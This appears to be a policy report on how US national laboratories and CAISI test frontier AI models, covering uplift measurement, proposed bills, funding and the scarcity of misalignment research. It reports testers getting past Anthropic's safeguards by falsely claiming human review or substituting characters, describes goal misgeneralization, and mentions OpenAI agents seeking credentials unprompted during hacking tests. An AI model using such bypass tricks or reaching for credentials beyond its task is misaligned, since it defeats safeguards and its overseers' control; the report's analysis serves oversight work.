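Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, do much of their own safety testing. They also work with the government, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The national laboratories have a narrower role. Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on biological risk, and NNSA has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risk.

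Both partnerships mainly concern the misuse of models to help make weapons. A model could pass every test of this kind and still be unreliable or misaligned.

### Why a company would go to a weapons laboratory

To find out whether its model could help someone design a nuclear bomb, a company needs people with security clearances and the right experience to grade the model's answers. Most of its staff could not tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, because the information needed to check is classified.

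The questions may be secret too. A detailed question about one material or measurement reveals that the person asking thinks it matters, so a weapons scientist can't type it into a company's website. The scientist could run the model on an isolated government computer, but then the company has to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable property. A national laboratory can legally hold both the secret questions and the weights.

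In biology, by contrast, much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, but novices often lack the practical skill to make an experiment work. Grading a model's written answers may not show whether it supplies that skill. A better test may need an equipped laboratory where volunteers carry out harmless procedures with the model's help.

Some developers want the government to do more of this work. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing them. It also argues that governments should invest in secure infrastructure for the tests. The weapons laboratories already have the expertise, sensitive data and secure infrastructure.

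### How a misuse test works

A model that only repeats what anyone could find in a library adds little danger. Testers can therefore compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve without it. The difference is often called uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Under a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), evaluations would have measured how much a frontier model increased a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. Officials would have set a "baseline risk" for the comparison, defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without a frontier model.

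Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 6 of them succeed (15 percent). Another 40 use both the internet and the model, and 14 succeed (35 percent). The uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points to 38, so the model might help barely or a great deal. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many volunteers.

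The baseline can also change. S.5616 applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the person in the baseline could still have used a smaller model. A year later, better small models might raise the baseline from 15 to 30 percent, while a new frontier model gets 40 percent of volunteers through the procedure. Uplift would then have fallen from 20 points to 10, even though more people succeed than before. A tester who reported only the uplift would make the situation look better than it was.

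Safeguards complicate the measurement further. Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). This lets testers measure abilities that the safeguards would hide. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards could help with 60 percent of a list of dangerous tasks, and that the safeguards block 95 percent of requests whatever the task. Testers who saw only the finished product would find that it helped with about 3 percent of the tasks, but a jailbreak that let half the requests through would raise that figure to 30 percent.

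Cleared scientists are most useful for measuring the 60 percent. Finding ways past the safeguards takes persistence and computing, and many organizations can do it, including Oak Ridge with Photon. In Anthropic's earlier work with CAISI, for example, SecureWorld reports that testers could get around the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Neither trick requires knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

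### CAISI's agreements with the developers

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and all the agreements are voluntary. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

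The Axios and SecureWorld accounts of the agreements don't mention CAISER or any other laboratory unit. This is weak evidence about who does the testing, because CAISI could ask a laboratory for help without naming it in a contract with a developer. CAISER has done red teaming for other agencies, but it is unclear how much of that work, if any, contributed to CAISI's evaluations of particular models.

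Even less is public about a newer federal program, a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The White House finalized it in August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had not released the text.

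The White House shared an outline of its review framework with a handful of technology companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology have asked the government to publish the terms of its reviews, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories take part in these tests.

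### Proposals for a larger role

S.5616, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the secretary of commerce.

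The office would have coordinated with eight agencies, including the Energy Department and NNSA, and each agency would have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The Energy Department would also have helped set standards for red teaming. The office would have drawn on the laboratories' knowledge through their parent agencies, but Commerce would have made the decision.

S.5616 would also have barred the office from requiring evaluations for any other kind of risk. Officials could have studied "unforeseen challenges" and reported on them to Congress every two years, but they could not have required developers to test for misalignment. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

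The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley with Democratic support, would give the Energy Department the leading role. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a system for approving models before they go on the market. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of energy would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, based on the program's test results. Supporters of this choice cite the department's supercomputers and national security research experience. But Biometric Update expects civil-liberties advocates and the industry to ask why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should approve AI models.

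The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it, and its prospects look poor. IAPP thought the chance of any AI safety law before the November 2026 election might be remote. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), in September senators were considering a different approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

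The third proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is a short policy document from November, not a bill, and names no author. It gives the laboratories a direct role. With NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies, they would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models and facilities.

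### Can anyone grade AI models like nuclear facilities?

The framework's hazard levels follow the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The department's experience with the nuclear categories is a good reason to include its laboratories. However, a nuclear facility's category depends largely on which radioactive materials it holds and how much of each, which inspectors can measure. A model's abilities are much harder to measure, and they can change when someone gives it new tools or better instructions.

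For misuse, the agencies could at least start from uplift. If they set the boundaries between levels at 10 and 30 percentage points, the model in the example above, with its range of 2 to 38 points, could belong to any of the three levels. The agencies would have to run larger trials or decide in advance to assign such a model to the highest level its range reaches. The second option would be safer and would give developers a reason to pay for larger trials.

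Loss of control is harder still. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that another proposal for federal rules depends on measures of loss of control that do not yet exist. The institute expects the necessary methods and assessors to take several years to develop. If so, the framework's six-month deadline might leave time for a rough list of warning signs, but probably not for a scale that examiners could use to rate a model reliably.

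It is also less obvious that the laboratories should lead this part of the work. They know far more than AI companies about nuclear weapons, but they have no comparable body of secret knowledge about why an AI agent ignores its instructions. Other agencies have already started on the problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for what it calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. NIST contributed through its AI center, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name and appears to be CAISI renamed. No Energy Department laboratory was a coauthor. The laboratories could still help by building realistic test settings, as Livermore has done for energy systems.

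The framework is better suited to overseeing models used inside companies. Companies usually use their most advanced models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that these models may pose greater risks of misuse, sabotage and loss of control, while testing of them is voluntary and uneven. S.5616's review would have applied only when a developer gave outsiders access to a model, whereas examiners working inside a company could see models that are never released.

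### Do the laboratories have enough computers and people?

The laboratories' supercomputers, which supporters of a larger role often mention, are less powerful than AI developers' machines. Frontier performs about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so it would need more than three years to train a model at S.5616's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A data center that just met the bill's definition of large, at 10²⁰ operations a second, could do the same work in under 12 days at full speed. The real gap is smaller, because Frontier's figure is for high-precision arithmetic, and the machine can do the lower-precision calculations used in AI training faster.

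Testers do not have to train the model, though, and running it takes far less computing. For classified tests, it matters more that the government owns the computer and can isolate it.

Specialists may be scarcer than computing power. CAISI has done 40 or more assessments since 2024, or nearly two a month. If the laboratories joined two new reviews every month, and each lasted the 90 days that S.5616 allowed, they would have about six under way at any time. Each would need specialists with security clearances, whose main jobs are in other work such as maintaining the nuclear arsenal or studying dangerous pathogens. A laboratory could reduce their workload by keeping a fixed set of secret questions and using software to grade routine answers, but they would still have to check the hard cases and replace questions that had become too easy.

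### Secrecy

The public cannot check a test without knowing what the testers asked, how well the model did and what the developer changed afterward. A company could announce that its model had passed a national laboratory's test without revealing that the test was easy. Neither Photon nor Livermore's testbeds appears to have led to public findings about a particular model, even though they don't obviously require as much secrecy as a test on bomb design.

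Defenders of the laboratories can reply that some questions have to stay secret no matter who asks them, and that civilian agencies keep secrets too. The White House, for example, has withheld even the procedure for its hacking tests, though the procedure is far less sensitive than a list of exploits.

A laboratory could keep its questions secret and still publish how many there were, which skills they covered, how the model scored with and without safeguards, and how specialists and novices scored on the same questions. It could also state whether the developer had fixed the problems and whether the laboratory had tested the model again. None of this would teach anyone to build a weapon. For nuclear tests, NNSA could have a second weapons laboratory repeat a sample of the work, which would give outsiders some assurance that the first had not made the test too easy.

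A terrorist could use a high score to choose a model, so a laboratory might reasonably wait to publish it until the developer had improved the safeguards. If the developer never did, the delay would protect the company as well as the public, so the laboratory would need a deadline after which officials would decide what to disclose.

### Overlap with CAISI

CAISI already has agreements with five leading developers. If the Energy Department ran a separate program, a company might have to give two agencies access to the same model, answer similar questions twice and reconcile conflicting advice. The agencies would also compete for the same few experts.

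But CAISI has weaknesses too. It has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld points out. In 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to the company. The laboratories are more durable, with long contracts and permanent facilities, but they also depend on the administration for money and direction. Moving the tests to the Energy Department would therefore not remove political pressure.

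The tests suggest a way to divide the work. CAISI can deal with the companies, study general abilities and look for ways around safeguards, while the laboratories handle questions that require classified knowledge or secure facilities. The laboratories may also be able to help with physical equipment. SecureWorld describes CAISI's current approach as largely limited to information technology, although companies are beginning to connect AI agents to industrial controls. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warns that an attacker could manipulate an agent that runs a physical network into switching off its security. Livermore's Mjölnir testbed and its successor were set up for energy systems, where such a failure could be serious.

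This would expand the laboratories' role, but by less than the Hawley bill proposes. It would also keep testing separate from approval. The laboratories' contractors can supply evidence about a model, but a federal official should make and defend any decision to keep a company's product off the market.

### Testing a product the laboratory uses

The laboratories use commercial AI models but do not sell them. Livermore uses Anthropic's Claude, Pacific Northwest uses it in its ALOHA tool, and the weapons laboratories built their Chandler prototype on Meta's models. A laboratory that depended on a model might hesitate to report a finding that would delay the next version or damage its relationship with the company.

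The usual reply is that a customer wants to know about faults in what it buys. This is more convincing for unreliability, since a laboratory would suffer if a model invented data or deleted files. It is less so for misuse, because a model that helped a stranger make a pathogen could still be useful to the laboratory's own staff.

A weapons laboratory could even want weaker safeguards, because its scientists may need a model to discuss nuclear materials that the public version should refuse to discuss. The company can meet both needs with separate versions, but the people who negotiate for the permissive version should not decide whether the public version is strict enough.

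Developers also influence CAISI's work. In its review of the other federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology objects to a plan for CAISI to develop its evaluation methods with the companies it would evaluate. Microsoft wants governments to draw on industry's expertise from the start while keeping authority over the requirements. Companies know their own models best, so excluding them would make the tests worse. A laboratory could take their technical advice and still choose the questions and the passing score.

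The laboratories are legally required to be free of conflicts of interest, but this doesn't obviously prevent one from testing a product it also buys. Giving each test to a laboratory that makes little use of the model would help, but this will become difficult if every laboratory adopts the same few products. If the laboratories used all the leading models widely, they might be less likely to favor one company, but they would still share an interest in keeping those models available. At a minimum, a laboratory should disclose its contracts with a developer whenever it tests that developer's model, and the testers should report to someone who isn't responsible for buying AI.

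## Who pays for this research, and what does the sponsor get?

The national laboratories get money for AI security research from Energy Department offices, from other agencies and companies that hire them, and from funds they control. The source can affect who chooses the research question and who sees the results. It is easier to find out who paid for a particular tool or paper than how much they paid, because the amounts are usually part of much larger budgets. None of the four laboratories appears to publish a total for AI security.

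### How money reaches a laboratory

In the simplest case, Congress funds an Energy Department office, which pays a laboratory to work on the office's mission. CESER, the department's cybersecurity office, supports Livermore's AI testbeds this way. NNSA programs work similarly, but their missions are nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and naval reactors.

Another federal agency can hire a laboratory through a strategic partnership project, as described in the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026). The federal acquisition rule *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects* requires the customer to reimburse the full cost. The DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* adds conditions for laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. A project must fit the laboratory's mission and must not harm its existing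 programs, compete directly with American companies or create a lasting burden for the department. The Office of Science's laboratories received about $1.26 billion for such projects in fiscal 2024.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a special case because the law gives its work the same status as the Energy Department's own. A laboratory therefore does not have to fit DHS work around other programs.

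Companies can also hire a laboratory under rules that the Department of Energy revised in *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026). Riskier projects get closer review, and the department protects intellectual property that federal money helped create. A company can instead sign a cooperative research agreement and share the work with the laboratory.

Finally, each laboratory has an internal fund, called Laboratory Directed Research and Development, for research that its own staff propose. The laboratory raises the money through a charge on its other work, including work for outside customers. If an agency commissions a $1 million job, the charge at 2025 rates adds about $31,000 at Oak Ridge and about $59,000 at Livermore. The Energy Department must agree to each internal project before it starts.

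The 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 internal projects in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). Oak Ridge funds its internal research through a charge on other work, and customers outside the Energy Department accounted for about 17 percent of the costs subject to that charge. Those customers therefore paid for roughly a sixth of the laboratory's internal research but did not choose any of it.

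In a report on the 2004 budget, a House committee called the charge a "tax" and objected to the form customers had to sign acknowledging that the internal research benefited them. The committee's investigators found that only a little more than half the customers could reliably certify that the research was consistent with the laws that funded them. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

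The laboratories now check that each group of customers gets at least as much relevant research as it pays for. But they sort customers into only three groups (defense, non-defense and homeland security), and one project can be relevant to all three. DHS's share of Oak Ridge's internal fund in 2025 was about $194,000. One average-sized project, at about $300,000, would have been enough to meet the requirement for DHS if the laboratory judged it relevant to homeland security.

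### Who paid for what

The table lists cases in which the payer, or at least the program behind the work, is public.

| Work | Laboratory | Sponsor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Oak Ridge | Internal fund | Workbench for attacking single images |
| AI model vulnerability research "at scale" | Oak Ridge | Internal fund | Results withheld |
| Cyberwheel | Oak Ridge | Internal fund | Simulator and trained network defenders |
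| Article on agents and the cyber arms race | Oak Ridge | A laboratory cybersecurity initiative | Magazine article |
| Tests of commercial security products | Oak Ridge | Navy | Evidence for a buyer |
| *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* | Livermore | Internal fund | Defense against jailbreaks |
| Mjölnir AI Testbed | Livermore | CESER | Testing service for energy companies |
| Trust Maturity Model | Sandia | NNSA | Rating system |

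Besides Young and colleagues' work on Lantern, Oak Ridge's internal fund paid for a project called "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale", which ended in fiscal 2025. ORNL's (2026) list of completed projects gives only the title, the names of five researchers and a note that the results are Controlled Unclassified Information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material.

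This project very probably produced Photon. Its team included Begoli, Sadovnik, Prasanna Balaprakash and Jack Hutchins. Balaprakash helped develop DeepHyper, the software that Photon adapts, and Hutchins commented on Photon's performance when ORNL announced it. ORNL announced the tool in March 2026 and dated the list of projects March 31. If this project did produce Photon, the restriction helps explain why the laboratory has published Photon's speed but not which models it broke or how often.

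ORNL was more open about Cyberwheel. The project's summary reports that trained agents could place decoys in networks they had not seen, and that the team had moved agents from the simulator to the more realistic emulator, a step Oesch and colleagues had listed as future work two years earlier. The summary gives no success rates, and neither project has a published cost. Projects in the part of the fund that paid for both cost an average of about $450,000 in fiscal 2025, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

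The funding for the article on the cyber arms race is harder to trace. Oesch and colleagues prepared it as part of Oak Ridge's Emerging and Cyber Security Technologies initiative, but they do not say who funded the initiative. The internal fund did not support it in fiscal 2025, but may have in an earlier year, or an outside customer may have paid for it.

The Energy Department's catalog lists NNSA as the sponsor of Steinmetz's poster on the Trust Maturity Model but does not name a program. NNSA also oversees Sandia, so it is hard to tell from the entry who asked for the work or why.

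### Did CAISER's founding partners fund it?

It is unclear whether DHS or the Air Force Research Laboratory has paid for a named CAISER project. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced the center, it named both as partners but mentioned no contract, grant or funded project. GovCIO Media & Research later described CAISER as "partnering" with the two agencies and with DARPA to bring its tools to the rest of the government. A partner may pay for research, or it may only supply problems, data or advice.

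The laboratories' accounts give a rough upper limit on what DHS could have paid in one year. The table shows the Department of Energy's cost figures for fiscal 2025, which cover all kinds of work, most of it unrelated to AI.

| Laboratory | NNSA | Defense Department | DHS | Internal fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $311 million | $93 million | $6 million | $65 million |
| Pacific Northwest | $446 million | $89 million | $75 million | $47 million |
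| Livermore | $2,333 million | $331 million | $21 million | $177 million |
| Sandia | $3,045 million | $1,293 million | $60 million | $265 million |

DHS accounted for $6.3 million of Oak Ridge's costs, or 0.3 percent. CAISER very probably did not receive all of it, and even if it had, DHS would not have been a large sponsor by the laboratory's standards. DHS spent about 12 times as much at Pacific Northwest, which has no comparable center. DHS may have spent more at Oak Ridge around CAISER's launch in 2023.

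The Air Force's spending is harder to identify in the accounts because its research laboratory's share is included in the Defense Department's $93 million, along with any work for the Army, the Navy and the defense agencies. Some of CAISER's sponsors may prefer not to be named. When Begoli and Sadovnik described the center's tests to the Defense Writers Group in 2024, they did not say which agencies had paid for the tests.

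### What the budgets show

CESER's budget is the most useful one for tracking AI security funding, because the office describes its AI program in some detail and funds both AI testbeds. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, except for the AI total, which comes from the department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

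| CESER money | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | $200.0 million | $190.0 million | $160.2 million |
| All AI work | $33.5 million | $25.5 million | $17.8 million |
| Livermore, all work | $42.8 million | $22.8 million | $26.1 million |
| Sandia, all work | $14.7 million | $16.6 million | $11.8 million |
| Pacific Northwest, all work | $15.3 million | $16.5 million | $12.1 million |
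| Oak Ridge, all work | $12.6 million | $22.1 million | $13.3 million |

The department has not published a separate figure for Mjölnir. All of CESER's AI money comes from one part of its budget. Livermore received $14.5 million from that part in fiscal 2026 for AI and other work, so CESER must have spent less than that on the testbed that year. But Mjölnir opened in April 2026, so Livermore probably built much of it with money from fiscal 2025, when it received $33.7 million from the same part of the budget.

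CESER's AI total also covers more than AI security. Its AI-FORTS program secures the AI systems that energy companies use, but it also uses AI to build defensive tools and studies attackers who use AI. For fiscal 2027 CESER wants to develop its testbeds further and get more companies to use them, but its AI total would be 47 percent lower than in 2025, while the whole office's budget would be 20 percent lower. The department describes the planned cut to AI-FORTS as slight, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless most of the reduction falls on other AI projects.

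The Energy Department as a whole requested $1.97 billion for AI in fiscal 2027, up from $889 million in 2026 and $769 million in 2025. But $1.2 billion of the request is for a new office that would mainly fund supercomputers and the Genesis program, and the other offices' AI budgets would fall back to about $769 million. These totals include purchases of commercial AI tools and don't list AI security separately. Money for testing AI could therefore shrink even as the department's total AI spending grows.

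### Do sponsors shape the questions?

Sponsors with their own missions seem to have paid for help with decisions. The Navy had to judge which security products worked, and Oak Ridge tested products for it. CESER is responsible for securing the energy supply, and Livermore built a service that lets utilities compare models before installing one. The labs more often used internal funds for general tools and methods. Lantern can attack many kinds of image model for any customer, and Livermore's jailbreak defense is not specific to one agency's systems.

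The Trust Maturity Model is an exception. NNSA is its listed sponsor, but the researchers designed the ratings for AI systems in general and tried them on a chatbot and on software that detects earthquakes. Customers also have some influence on internally funded research. ORNL says the initiatives its main internal program supported in 2025 matched the laboratory's own plan and "emerging sponsor needs". Photon is probably an example, since Begoli's case for it was that agencies needed faster assessments. A laboratory may use its own money to build a tool it hopes agencies will later pay to use.

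Oak Ridge's other internal projects also suggest that a laboratory free to choose its own research will not necessarily do more work on attacks against AI. The laboratory completed six projects under its AI initiative in fiscal 2025. Three used machine learning to protect networks or connected devices, and one searched for new materials. "Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications" was largely about forecasting floods, weather and the flow of water into reservoirs. Its researchers also developed ways to explain the forecasts and measure their uncertainty, which is a form of assurance against ordinary error. Only the sixth project, which probably led to Photon, was clearly about weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

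The best evidence of a sponsor's influence comes from Begoli's career. His team set aside its questions about poisoned and leaking models while its duty was to the veterans whose records it held. He later made those questions the main subject of a center for AI security. Comparing one researcher's work under two mandates is more informative than comparing unrelated projects at different laboratories. But this comparison relies on his recollection, and the field had also changed. He told reporters that in 2017 perhaps two or three people were thinking about such problems.

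Eight cases are too few to show how strong the effect is in general. Researchers look for sponsors who already share their interests, so a match between a sponsor's mission and a project does not prove that the sponsor changed the question. The public cases are also a biased sample. Internal projects normally appear in an annual list, even if the results are secret, while an agency that hires a laboratory to test a system may never disclose the test. The undisclosed tests are likely to be the ones most closely tied to a sponsor's needs. A list of the proposals each sponsor rejected would be better evidence, because it would show which questions researchers wanted to ask but could not get funded.

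The DOE Office of Science warns of a related danger in outside work, a "job-shop mentality" in which a laboratory accepts many projects that bring in money but do little to improve its abilities. It looks especially closely at any laboratory where outside work approaches 20 percent of the operating budget. Based on 2025 cost figures, and excluding DHS as the office does, the share was about 17 percent at Oak Ridge and 22 percent at Pacific Northwest. In AI security, a laboratory could end up testing one product after another for different agencies without learning why the same weaknesses keep appearing.

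## How much of the work concerns misalignment rather than attack?

Of the 33 laboratory works classified below, 15 mainly study attacks, 13 ordinary errors, 5 misuse, and none misalignment. Several laboratory researchers list alignment as an interest or mention dangers from AI itself, but their published experiments rarely test whether a model pursues aims that nobody gave it.

### Counting the works

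The count covers the papers, talks, tools, testbeds and research projects discussed so far that one of the four laboratories produced or helped produce. Each must deal with how an AI system or a security product can fail or do harm. This leaves out systems built for other purposes, such as the Chandler model and the ALOHA agent, as well as job notices, policy comments and partnership announcements. Two versions of the same work count as one.

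Each work goes under whichever of the four kinds of failure described at the outset it mainly studies, with ordinary errors listed under reliability.

| Laboratory | Attack | Misuse | Reliability | Misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Livermore | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Sandia | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Pacific Northwest | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All four | 15 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 33 |

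The next table shows where each work went, so that a reader who disagrees can recount.

| Cause | Oak Ridge | Livermore | Sandia | Pacific Northwest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Lantern, Photon, clinical trials for security software, polyglot files, shrunken models, image sharpening | Automatic bounds for certificates, poisoning of smoothed models, COPA, robustness scaling laws, jailbreak patch, Mjölnir | Kegelmeyer's attack scheme, supply chain survey, three-part test for embedded models | None |
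| Misuse | Cyber arms race, *Living Off the LLM* | Unlearning, *AegisLLM*, *STAR-1* | None | None |
| Reliability | *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Cyberwheel, assurance for science | *TrustLLM*, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, *A Winning Hand*, Stormbreaker | Credibility evidence, verification and validation, ratings of explanations, Trust Maturity Model | Neurosymbolic reasoning, reward design |

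Several works cover more than one cause of failure. *TrustLLM* includes tests of manipulation, Mjölnir covers equipment failures as well as attacks, and Pacific Northwest's neurosymbolic study measured both resistance to attack and calibration. A second reader might well move five or six works between the attack and reliability columns, but that would not add any to the misalignment column.

The 33 works are those with enough public description to classify, so they are not a random sample and favor laboratories that publicize their research. Pacific Northwest has only two entries largely because its work is hard to find. Even in a random sample, finding none in 33 would not rule out a true share of up to about 9 percent, by the same formula that applied to Sandia's defective parts (1 − 0.05^(1/33)). The count also excludes classified work, where a laboratory might study a military agent's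 behavior without publishing anything.

Some unclassified testing is missing too. Sandia National Laboratories lists a pilot in which staff from Sandia and Livermore worked with the AI Safety Institute to red-team a language model for biosafety. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) announced that it was one of ten national laboratories on a federal task force that evaluates models before deployment, partly to see whether people could use them for harmful activities. Including both would add mainly to the misuse column.

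General web and preprint searches on December 6, 2026 found no paper identifiably from any of the four laboratories on misalignment, deception or reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend). The searches did not cover the laboratories' publication databases or combine every term with every laboratory, so they are weak evidence that no such papers exist. By contrast, NIST has published an explanation of reward hacking and of how models cheat on evaluations.

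### Jailbreaks and the word "alignment"

A jailbreak is both an attack and a form of misuse, so work on jailbreaks could be counted as either. The count treats work on breaking or strengthening safeguards as attack (Photon and Livermore's jailbreak patch) and work on what a model should withhold as misuse (unlearning, *AegisLLM* and *STAR-1*). The totals would be 18 for attack and 2 for misuse if all five were counted as attack, or 13 and 7 if all five were counted as misuse.

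A jailbroken model could also be called misaligned, since its developers did not intend the answer it gives. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines misalignment this broadly, as behavior that diverges from what developers or users intended. Its examples range from a model that tells someone to walk to a car wash to one that lies in pursuit of a deeper goal. Almost all 33 works would qualify under that definition, and the term would no longer separate a model that was hacked from one that misbehaves without being attacked. The distinction matters because the harmful aim in a jailbreak comes from the user, and a model that resisted every jailbreak could still break rules when working unsupervised on a hard task.

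Livermore's alignment work is harder to classify. The lab describes Kailkhura's team as "aligning AI models with scientific and national security objectives", and teaching a model to follow safety rules, as *STAR-1* does, is one of the main defenses against misalignment. But *STAR-1* mostly concerns harmful requests, not whether a model would break a rule to finish a harmless task. The "human-alignment studies" in the title of Livermore's 2024 paper on image classifiers use "alignment" in a different sense, comparing the model's labels with people's.

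Pacific Northwest's reward-design paper also comes close to misalignment research, since a badly chosen reward can teach an agent the wrong aim, but its purpose was to train better network defenders. In another paper from the same laboratory, neurosymbolic systems sometimes reached correct answers through shortcuts, which resembles learning the wrong goal. A generous count would include these two papers and *STAR-1*, for a total of 3 misalignment works out of 33.

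### What the laboratories say

On its current page, CAISER promises to harden AI systems against "adversarial threats". Oak Ridge National Laboratory had earlier reported that, after the center's one-day summit, Shaun Gleason, the director of the laboratory's Science-Security Initiative, called for tools against threats "faced by" AI systems and threats that "emanate from" them. The second kind could include a model that does harm unprompted, but Gleason probably meant misuse, because he went on to predict a "cat and mouse game" with adversaries who disrupt, destroy and misuse AI. The laboratory's page on its wider AI Initiative supports that reading, since it describes CAISER's subject as the "security and misuse" of AI tools.

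At the summit, Begoli spoke of understanding "the threat of AI to us as humans", and the afternoon sessions were a philosophical discussion of the nature of AI and how society might adjust to it. Oak Ridge does not appear to have published any misalignment research as a result.

At Sandia, support for studying such dangers goes back at least to early 2024, when Bill Miller, a fellow in national security programs, told Sandia Lab News (2024) that research was needed if AI was to "not itself become an existential threat". His colleague Ann Speed agreed that this was the main reason for such research. They were discussing work in which researchers gave language models tests that included a measure of neuroticism. The results varied enormously on everything except neuroticism, and the researchers took this variation as a sign that the results were not repeatable. A Sandia technical report on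 these models is titled *Assessing the nature of large language models: A caution against anthropocentrism*.

This is reliability research prompted by a broader worry. If a model's answers about itself change from one attempt to the next, anyone testing for misalignment can learn little from a single questionnaire about how the model will behave.

### Should attack come first?

The best argument for the laboratories' emphasis on attack is that their sponsors have real enemies. A hostile state has good reason to hide a tank from a vision system or slip an infected file past a malware detector. Some sponsors have also decided to tolerate a degree of misalignment. *Off Target* (2026), a paper on alignment and national security from the think tank CNAS, points to the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of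 imperfect alignment".

Attacks are also easier to measure than misalignment. A researcher can check whether an altered image changes the label a model assigns, then run the same attack again after adding a defense. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that ordinary evaluations test what a model can do, whereas alignment evaluations have to find out whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. The institute calls alignment evaluations "still nascent".

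Research on attacks also provides some protection against misalignment. As CNAS notes, many tools for detecting and limiting damage apply to both, and a model that an enemy has compromised may act much like a misaligned one. AI companies, meanwhile, have the models and training records needed to study misalignment, and a commercial reason to fix it.

CNAS nevertheless argues that misalignment needs separate attention, partly because improving a model can make it worse. Greater capability usually helps a weak system that has the right goal, but it also lets a system that has learned the wrong goal achieve it more often. Testing may also fail to reveal the wrong goal. In one experiment that CNAS describes, an agent was trained on an obstacle course where a coin was always at the right-hand end, so its training scores could not show whether it had learned to reach the coin or to run to the right.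 When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

The paper also argues that companies probably will not do enough on their own, because competing for customers takes the same scarce staff and computers that alignment research needs. It recommends that federal research agencies fund basic alignment research and that CAISI add alignment to its work.

The difficulty of measuring misalignment is a weak reason for a national laboratory not to study it. Sandia developed its credibility methods when it faced a similar lack of direct evidence after nuclear testing ended. The argument from adversaries is stronger, but it fits an image classifier better than an agent with tools and a long task, because a classifier can't start looking for credentials on its own. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI looked for credentials without any adversary's encouragement.

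### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and prove it by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

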